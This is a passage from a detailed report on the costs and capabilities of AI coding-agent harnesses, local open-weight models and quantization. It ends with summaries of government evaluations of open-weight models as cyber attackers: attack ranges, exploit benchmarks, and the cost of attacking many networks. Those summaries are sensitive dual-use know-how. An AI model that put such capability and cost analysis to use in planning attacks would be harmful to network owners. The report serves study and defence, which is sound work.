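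Context compression saved the most tokens but lowered both scores. Hu and colleagues think it removed details that the agent needed later. With Qwen3.7-Max, the agent also stopped after 62 steps instead of 104. Since total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, the shorter runs could account for the whole saving.

A model can also write the harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with a 49-line Python harness and had each model alternate between solving tasks and rewriting its own harness. After five rounds of 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had 430 lines in the first of three runs. On held-out tasks, it scored about five points above the starting version and roughly level with Codex. GLM-5.3's harness did about as well as Claude Code. Weaker models were worse at rewriting their harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Luna's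 final version scored below the starting one.

Xu works independently, so this kind of project doesn't require a laboratory's staff. The result also means the 49-line version was already within about six points of the commercial harnesses on average. Writing a usable harness is cheap, but finding out which additions improve it is expensive.

### Tuning it

The cost of a benchmark run depends heavily on the model and the task. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per ProgramBench task, or about $760 for all 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much because it made 475 calls per task, compared with 93 for Opus. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports a cost of $27 to $34 for running the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B on all 361 tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen.

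Small improvements are expensive to confirm. If two versions of a harness each solve about half of their tasks, each version needs about 2,100 independent runs to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to three percentage points. Those runs would cost around $200 per version at GUI-HARVEST's price of about nine cents a task, or more than $4,000 at $2 a task. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs, but a developer with a few dozen tasks still won't be able to tell whether a small gain is real.

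In automatic search, a model does this work. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol budgets of $5, $10 and $25 to improve an agent that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Each model decided which changes to make and when to pay for a test.

*MESH-Harness* (2026) describes a larger search in which Claude Opus 5 wrote interchangeable harness parts and DeepSeek V4 Flash performed the tasks. The search tried 40 combinations of parts for each of four kinds of work. Searching and testing cost $167 in total, or $33 to $51 for each kind of work, and the final tests accounted for only $2 of the total. The chosen harnesses scored 5.6 to 7.8 points above the first combinations tried. Meta-Harness, an earlier search method, cost $195 for the same work and scored lower on all four kinds.

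Searching for a better harness costs less when it takes fewer test runs. *AutoSaddler* reports that running the agent cost considerably more than the model calls used to plan changes to its harness. The AutoSaddler method reached 67.7% on its development tasks after 391 runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400 runs.

A search can also make a harness cheaper to run. The harness found by *HarnessFlow* (2026) cost an average of $0.232 per task with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-written harnesses. Compared with the cheapest hand-written harness, a $40 search would pay for itself after about 240 tasks.

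Careful research costs more than a single search. Hu and colleagues estimate that their whole study, including the comparison of ten models, cost over $7,000, even with large discounts. At full list price, the Qwen3.7-Max input for the component experiments alone would have cost about $16,000.

### Running it on 200 tasks

A ProgramBench task, which is a long programming job, costs $10.30 to run with mini-SWE-agent and Qwen3.7-Max, before a 50% launch discount. Hu and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent used 3.98 million input tokens and 46,763 output tokens per task with this model, while NanoHarness used 4.63 million input tokens. Qwen Cloud's *Qwen3.7-Max* lists $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, so mini-SWE-agent's input costs $9.95 and its output costs $0.35.

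Most of that input is history that the harness has already sent. Providers charge less for text they can read from a cache, and Qwen Cloud's price is $0.25 per million tokens. It charges $3.125 per million to put new text in the cache. If a share *h* of the input comes from the cache, the average price per million input tokens is

0.25*h* + 3.125(1 − *h*)

If the history grows by the same amount at each of *n* steps, only 2/(*n* + 1) of the total input is new, or about 2% for a run of 104 steps. Real runs cache slightly less than the other 98%. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, reports average cache rates of 94% to 97% for three working harnesses. The table assumes 95% and uses the September 2026 off-peak prices for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which are $0.022 per million cached input tokens, $0.66 for other input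 and $1.98 for output.

| Model and harness | Per task, no cache | Per task, 95% cached | 200 tasks, no cache | 200 tasks, 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent | $10.30 | $1.92 | $2,059 | $383 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, NanoHarness | $12.06 | $2.31 | $2,412 | $462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mini-SWE-agent | $6.82 | $0.72 | $1,365 | $145 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, NanoHarness | $7.33 | $0.79 | $1,466 | $157 |

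NanoHarness adds 7% to 20% to the bill, while caching cuts it by a factor of five to nine, so a small group can save more by checking that its cache works than by removing components. DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs less per task even though it uses more than twice as many tokens.

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba has not released the model's weights, although Hu and colleagues describe the Qwen family as open-weight. Users who have the hardware can move DeepSeek-V4-Pro to their own servers if its price rises, but they can't do this with Qwen3.7-Max.

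### Cost per solved task

An agent with a low cost per attempt can still have a high cost per solved task if it usually fails. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the cost per solved task is *c*/*s*. For example, an agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task. The formula leaves out the cost of the time people spend checking the results, which can be more than the cost of the tokens.

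GUI-HARVEST's optimised harness raised the average cost of an attempt from 7.6 to 9.5 cents and the success rate, *s*, from 38.6% to 50.9%, so the cost per solved task fell slightly, from 19.6 to 18.6 cents. We can't calculate this cost for ProgramBench's launch results, because no agent fully rebuilt a program and *s* was zero. Hu and colleagues' scores can't replace *s*, because a program that passes half its tests doesn't count as half a solved task.

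*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. It used nearly identical instructions for each harness and limited each attempt to 15 minutes. Its token figures include failed attempts.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax M2.5 |
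|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates with the same model differed by no more than eight points. Cached tokens cost much less than new ones, which casts doubt on Vats and Golev's argument that OpenCode therefore costs about 40 times as much per solved task.

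The token counts for Goose also look too low. They average about 560 to 750 tokens per turn, even though Goose loads a list of the project's files at the start and an agent normally resends its history each turn. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out some of the repeated input. The other two harnesses, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, report tokens in the same way, so comparing them gives a safer estimate of how much the choice of harness affects token use. OpenCode used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK.

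OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions to six tasks with one model and eight with the other, while Goose and OpenCode submitted none. A user of OpenHands-SDK would therefore need more time to check its work.

imec ran its models on dedicated chips, so it paid by the hour instead of by the token. It gave Claude Code, Codex and Pi the same 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B ran on one Nvidia H200 chip and GLM-5.3-Flash on four, at a rental price of $4.54 per chip per hour.

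| Model | Harness | Solved | Hours | Chip rental | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 2.07 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 2.26 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 2.24 | $10.17 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 1.26 | $22.88 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 2.48 | $45.04 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 2.48 | $45.04 | $1.41 |

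Switching GLM-5.3-Flash from Codex to Claude Code doubled the cost without solving more tasks. Claude Code sent 2.5 times as much input and produced nearly twice as much output. With Qwen3.8-27B, the two harnesses cost almost the same. imec reports in its headline that the cost of a solved task rises from $0.35 to $0.70, but it calculated those figures by dividing the bill by all 64 tasks, including the failures.

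These low costs depend on keeping the chips busy, which imec did by running eight agents at once. If imec had done the Claude Code runs with Qwen3.8-27B one after another, they would have taken up to 16.6 hours and cost about $75, although each might have run faster alone. imec also left out runs in which Pi got stuck repeating the same text until a four-hour limit stopped it. One such run would have raised the cost for Qwen3.8-27B from about $10 to at least $18.

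Figures from software vendors need more caution. In *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, written for a company that sells evaluation tools, Wang (2026) reports costs of $0.73 to $1.27 per solved SWE-bench task for open-weight models and $4 to $5 for closed ones. The data had no official grades, so Wang used a language model to grade the runs. It passed all 138 of Claude Opus 4.5's runs in Claude Code, whereas Opus 4.5 scores about 77% on SWE-bench Verified in other harnesses with the official tests. If the grading was too lenient, the true cost per solved task is higher.

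In Wang's table, Kimi K2.5 used 0.33 million tokens per SWE-bench task in one harness and 2.58 million in another, even though Wang writes that the choice of harness barely affects token cost.

### Keeping it working

A harness update can raise running costs even when the model stays the same. During imec's tests, an update to Claude Code broke its caching, and the share of input read from the cache fell from 97% to 30%. At Qwen3.7-Max's prices, that would make input about seven times as expensive. imec noticed because it was monitoring the server, but a user who checked only whether the agent finished its tasks might not notice until the bill arrived.

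Ordinary software tests don't catch this kind of fault reliably. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several drops in Qwen Code's quality or efficiency to specific changes, and all of those changes had passed the project's automatic checks. Changes to context management and the code that connects to the model carried the most risk. About 30% of the code changes in the five harnesses they studied fixed bugs, so a group that maintains its own harness can expect to spend much of its time fixing them.

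A regular test on a few dozen tasks would be affordable. At imec's prices, running 64 tasks on one chip costs about $10. A test of that size is large enough to reveal a doubling in token use, but too small to detect a three-point fall in the success rate.

Changing models doesn't always require another harness search. The text harnesses from *MESH-Harness* still outperformed Meta-Harness's on three other models. But the choice of model can affect the running cost far more than the choice of harness. The final text tests cost $0.17 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $6.89 with Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 3.6 points higher.

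Prices also change after a group has built its system. In May 2026, DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at $0.435 per million uncached input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. With 95% caching, a mini-SWE-agent run on ProgramBench would have cost about $0.33. By September, the same run would have cost $0.72 off-peak and $1.45 during peak hours.

### Which costs keep small groups out?

The cost of writing a harness and running it on a modest number of tasks excludes few people. A group could start with mini-SWE-agent, spend $40 on an automatic search, and run 200 long tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for about $150 if caching works. It would also need someone with the time and skill to diagnose failures.

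Thorough testing is harder to afford. A hobbyist probably can't spend $7,000 to learn which components help, although a small company might. Hu and colleagues published their results, so anyone can avoid some of this expense by copying the components that worked for them.

Running the largest models on private servers is the cost most likely to keep a small group out. At imec's rate, one H200 costs about $3,300 for 30 days of continuous use. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for Kimi K3 would cost about $209,000 at the same rate. A group can pay a hosting company instead, but it then depends on that company's prices and rules.

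## What can an agent on a consumer computer do?

A group that can't afford 64 accelerators can run a smaller open-weight model on a computer it already owns. The model costs nothing per token and works offline. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with about 30 billion parameters fits in the memory of a good laptop or gaming computer. The model may still be unusable as an agent, because the computer also needs enough memory for a long history and has to process that history at a tolerable speed.

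### Memory for the weights and the history

The weights take up this many bytes:

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. They need 54 GB at the original 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

The KV cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

The model stores a key and a value for every token, but only in layers with full attention, the mechanism that relates each token to all the earlier ones. According to Qwen's model card, 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and each has four key-value heads of size 256. The other 48 layers keep a state that doesn't grow with the text. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value.

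| Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens (the model's standard limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| KV cache | 2.1 GB | 8.4 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Total | 15.6 GB | 21.9 GB | 30.7 GB |

A model with full attention in all 64 layers would need 33.6 GB for the cache alone at 128,000 tokens, so the newer design makes a big difference on computers with little memory.

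A 128,000-token context would leave a 24 GB laptop about 2 GB for the operating system, the harness and whatever program the agent is testing, so its owner has to accept a shorter context or lower precision. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB of its own memory and could just about hold the full context. Qwen measured several of the model's published agent scores with a 256K context, so a user with room for only 32,000 tokens is unlikely to match them on long tasks.

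### Reading speed and writing speed

A model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. It handles many prompt tokens at once, so prefill speed depends mostly on computing power. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the computer must read every parameter that token uses from memory, so writing speed usually depends on memory speed.

A dense model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 17.5 GB, compared with 13.5 GB for the dense model, but the computer reads only about 1.5 GB of it per token,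 a ninth of what it reads for the dense model.

In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Ollama, a program for serving models locally. The download was 22 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter. With contexts of around 50,000 tokens, the model used up to 30 GB of memory and generated about 40 tokens per second on a recent Mac Mini and 30 on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer for AI work. Raschka considers anything above 20 to 30 tokens per second reasonable for an agent.

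The dense model is much slower on similar hardware. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, the developer nasutton ran a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip and 24 GB of memory. The model wrote about 10 tokens per second and read about 90. At that reading speed, every 1,000 tokens of prompt add about 11 seconds of waiting. A data-centre chip can read more than 10,000 tokens per second, so users of hosted models hardly notice a long system prompt.

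### Nine harnesses on one laptop

On this laptop, nasutton tested nine harnesses on the same eight Python exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program, and ran each exercise three times. All the harnesses used the same model server and a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, and each run had a 20-minute limit. In the table, the first prompt includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's request.

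| Harness | First prompt, tokens | Wait before the first word | Context left for work | Passed, of 24 | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1,171 | 12 s | 96% | 11 | 14 |
| Pi | 2,008 | 22 s | 94% | 19 | 7 |
| chad | 2,563 | 26 s | 92% | 24 | 0 |
| Cline | 5,876 | 64 s | 82% | 17 | 0 |
| Codex | 7,804 | 88 s | 76% | 19 | 5 |
| dsh | 8,052 | 94 s | 75% | 18 | 0 |
| Goose | 9,617 | 110 s | 70% | 22 | 3 |
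| Crush | 16,263 | 200 s | 49% | 18 | 8 |
| OpenCode | 18,046 | 226 s | 44% | 15 | 13 |

An OpenCode user waits almost four minutes before the model writes anything, and the prompt takes up more than half of the context. Some harnesses also send extra requests, such as one to title the session. OpenCode sent 33 of these and Crush sent 51, and nearly all of them competed with the agent's work for the laptop's one graphics processor.

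The waiting times are more reliable than the pass counts because, for all the rows above, they come from the server rather than the harnesses. The author builds chad, the harness with the best result, specifically for this model on Apple computers, and asks readers not to treat the counts as a ranking. mini-SWE-agent had the shortest prompt but timed out most often. In several rows the passes and timeouts add up to more than 24, presumably because some agents had written correct code before their time ran out.

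After the first turn, the server can usually reuse the KV cache. It reused 94% to 100% of each later prompt, and the typical wait fell to between one and ten seconds. A harness that breaks the cache slows an agent far more on a laptop than in a data centre. Raschka describes a Claude Code run with 578,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens over 25 turns. At the laptop's speeds, a run of that size would take about 11 minutes if the cache supplied 97% of the input, and nearly two hours if it supplied none.

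Raschka reports in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses* that Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as Codex when both ran the same local models, and imec found a similar difference with GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Fewer bits and long tasks

Laptop owners can free memory by quantizing the model further. Developers often test quantized models on questions with single answers, which can miss serious damage. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME mathematics problems, compared with 97.7% for the 16-bit original, but solved only 63% as many programming tasks on DeepSWE. A DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens.

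The table shows how many of the 113 DeepSWE tasks each version solved. Unsloth, which publishes quantized models, tested the first group in mini-SWE-agent with at least three attempts per task. Kim tested the second group in Claude Code with one attempt.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per parameter | Tasks solved | Share of the original's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Unsloth's test | 16 | 45.7 | 100% |
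| Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 90% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 29.0 | 63% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 24.5 | 54% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 14.5 | 32% |
| Original, Kim's test | 16 | 44 | 100% |
| NariQ | 3.0 | 47 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.5 | 46 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.0 | 33 | 75% |

With ordinary methods, the loss is small near 4 bits and grows quickly at 3 bits or below. Kim's method, NariQ, seems to avoid most of the loss down to 2.5 bits. To find which parts of a model need precision, many methods run it on short passages from the web. NariQ instead uses records of the original model working as an agent, and counts errors only in the text the model wrote, not in the files and tool results it read. The 2.5-bit version takes up 8.4 GB, which would free about 5 GB on a laptop compared with the 4-bit version.

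That result needs confirmation. Kim tested one model and made one attempt at each task, so the apparent improvement over the original is too small to distinguish from random variation. The software is also tuned for a single generation of Nvidia chips and runs more slowly on others.

Long inputs may cause some of the damage. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that quantized models became worse at retrieving information from inputs of more than 64,000 tokens, and that the loss grew as inputs got longer. An agent depends on this kind of retrieval when it needs a detail from a file it read 80 steps earlier.

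### Fewer bits and tool calls

An agent can make many more mistakes with little change in its final score. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested 16-bit and 4-bit versions of several models as customer-service agents. Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% on telephone-support tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were real tools that belonged to the customer, such as the airplane-mode switch on the customer's phone.

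The score held up because the benchmark allows an agent ten failed calls before ending the attempt. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. An agent that can't undo its mistakes or has a strict time limit could suffer in the same way.

The damage from quantization depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B rarely called a missing tool, doing so in 0.38% of calls at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues argue that quantization mostly amplifies mistakes a model already makes, by changing decisions that were already close. If so, a user could check which mistakes a model tends to make at full precision before choosing a 4-bit version. The harness can also reduce these errors. When it responded to each failed call by listing the available tools and asking for a correction, the 4-bit Gemma's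 rate of calls to missing tools fell to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%.

At 4 bits, older coding models also changed more in behaviour than in score. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models competition programming problems and a tool for running their code. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. But one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved no problems without using the tool, down from 17, and 25 with it, up from 10. The models solved at most 14% of the problems, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

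Studies disagree about how much reducing a model to 8 bits harms it. Jang and colleagues found almost no damage, but *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that an 8-bit research agent retried 3.5 times as often and took longer overall, even though it computed each step 45% faster. The results may differ because Jang and colleagues reduced only the weights, while that agent also stored its intermediate values in 8 bits.

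Small comparisons can also give opposite results depending on the prompt. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested whether 8-bit or 4-bit agents recover more often when a tool fails temporarily. With Qwen2.5-7B, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher under one prompt, while the 8-bit version's was 35 points higher under another. That comparison used only ten tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim about quantized agents based on one prompt.

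### How small errors add up

If an agent must complete 100 steps without a single error and gets each step right 99% of the time, it will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), assuming errors are independent. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. A test of single answers could easily miss that half-point difference, but on the long task it changes the success rate by 24 percentage points. This may partly explain why a 3-bit model can do well on AIME and badly on DeepSWE.

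Real agents don't follow this formula closely, mainly because they can correct errors. In the Gemma test, the agent recovered from 55% of failed calls at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. If the agent in the example corrected 55% of its errors, it would succeed about 64% of the time instead of 37%.

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks. If the agent were 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98.1% reliable on the other half, its average would still be 99%. But it would finish 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall.

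Other features of real work make errors more damaging than the formula suggests. A mistaken assumption stays in the agent's history and can lead to more mistakes. The agent has no reason to revisit an error that produces no message, such as a wrong fix that passes the agent's own tests. Recovery also takes extra steps. The 4-bit Gemma made 9.4 tool calls per task, compared with 7.3 at 16 bits, and on a laptop each extra call adds waiting time and uses up context.

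### Which tasks do local agents finish?

Local agents can finish short programming tasks with clear tests. Raschka gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B five small problems, such as finding a bug or a security flaw. It solved four in Qwen Code and all five in Claude Code. In a test without a harness, where it only had to choose and describe the right action, it got three of five similar problems right. On one of the problems it missed, it asked for clarification when it should have opened a file. Gemma 4 E2B, which needs at most about 8 GB, got none right in that test, and Raschka would use it only for very narrow tasks. The test sets are tiny, but the mistakes are typical of weak agents.

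In *Agents on Rails*, Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on more realistic work in applications built with Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for websites. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 48 of 63 runs (76%), placing it in the middle of the 16 models tested. Claude Opus 5 led with 92%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70%. Qwen took a median of 27 minutes per run, 1.7 times as long as the next-slowest model, and the testers had to raise their time limit from 30 minutes to 60.

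Dementyev and colleagues call this impressive for a model that might run on a laptop, but they used a hosted model and rented computing environments, and they don't mention quantization. Their result shows what the model can do with good hardware. A laptop generating 10 tokens per second would probably take much longer.

Agents on consumer computers still can't complete most long tasks. Even the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B solved only about 40% of the DeepSWE tasks. A typical DeepSWE history is 92,000 tokens, almost three times what nasutton's set-up on a 24 GB laptop could hold. Even with enough memory, the laptop would need 17 minutes to read such a history once. The harness could shorten the history, but it might remove details the agent needs.

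Experienced users plan around these limits. In *Building a Reliable Local Coding Agent*, the developer augmentedmind describes running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a machine like the DGX Spark and no longer expecting correct code on the first attempt. Raschka finds models of this size good enough for many tasks but still does most daily work with Codex and Claude Code. A suitable harness matters too. The model gpt-oss-20b, also small enough for a home computer, needed its original tools and message format to reach its published scores.

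### How far behind is consumer hardware?

On 15 August 2025, Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how far models that run on a consumer computer lag behind the best models of any size. It put the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost less than $2,500. In 2026, the largest open-weight models had a somewhat shorter lag, averaging four months.

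The estimate is more than a year old and is based on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, none of which requires an agent to work through a long task. Benchmark tuning, which Epoch AI considers more likely with small models, may again make the lag look shorter than it is. The lag is probably even longer for agents on a laptop, because quantization and a short context also reduce their ability.

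In mid-2026, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the forecast implies a longer lag of about two years behind the best closed models.

On the Rails tasks, though, Qwen3.8-27B already beat GLM-5.2, 76% to 67%. The difference is only about six runs, and a 4-bit version on a gaming card might not keep the lead. If it did, the lag for that kind of work would be much shorter than Osman expects.

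## How much does this spread help attackers?

People who break into computer networks can download the same models and harnesses as everyone else. But they already had tools such as programs that scan the internet for known weaknesses or try leaked passwords, and they could buy or steal access to a closed agent. An open-weight model in a public harness adds to the danger only if attackers can use it to do something new, or to do the same things more cheaply, faster or with less risk of being stopped.

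### Testing open-weight models as attackers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models in computer security. It put two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

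One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rates 18 as solvable by a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 by someone with one to three years' experience, 19 by someone with three to ten years, and 8 only by experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

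GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The low token limit doesn't seem to explain these results, because both open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The other part used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

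On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for this work even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models here by more than seven months, the top of AISI's headline range.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. A better harness might help with a planning problem, but probably not with missing knowledge. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark favours a version of the planning explanation, suggesting that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in that view, though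 the longer lag on the ranges is consistent with his claim.

AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Closed models might do better in a stronger harness too, so tuning could raise all the scores without shortening the lag. The ranges were also easier to attack than a well-defended network, because they had no active defenders or defensive software and agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI has only a few ranges and considers them weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

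The open-weight models were cheaper. The last column of the table covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and its closest match | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and its closest match | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |

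AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount. At DeepSeek's higher September rate for cached input, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2.20.

Even $85 is far less than an expert would charge for 20 hours of work, so the price of the model is unlikely to decide whether someone attacks one valuable target. The price matters more to someone who wants to attack many targets. Runs of this size against 200 networks would cost about $17,000 with Opus and $240 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the July prices, although DeepSeek V4-Pro would get less far in each network.

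### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploit development

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI released its weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

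The average scores on ExploitBench come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the closed models, especially at finishing an exploit. The closed models had their external safeguards turned off, which members of the public can't do, so the table compares the models' capabilities. An ordinary attacker would probably find a smaller difference between Kimi K3 and a closed service, because the closed service would block some requests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

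Kimi K3 also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, though, and on a defended network each failure could alert the defenders.

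The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in a separate evaluation. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often finished the early stages but never a whole scenario. Closed models had first solved scenarios from this set only in early 2026. But when Irregular asked Kimi K3 to find unknown weaknesses in real software, the model made progress but produced no confirmed results.

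### How a short lag can leave a wide gap

Open-weight models can lag closed models by four to seven months and still score less than half as high, because the score gap depends on how much closed models improved during those months.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/4.7</sup> times as long, which is 1.8 times for a four-month lead and 2.8 times for a seven-month lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two closed models tested that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above this trend. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, while the joint evaluation compared Kimi K3 with the strongest models available after it.

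The results for GLM-5.2 alone show the same thing. CAISI rated its overall security skills about equal to those of Opus 4.6, which was released in February. But in CAISI's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Exploit development may also be a particular weakness of open-weight models. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain the weakness, because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so the training data would contain few examples of such attacks. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of attack skills to open ones. But the accusation is unproven, and Kimi K3 could also have scored low because Moonshot didn't train it much on exploit development.

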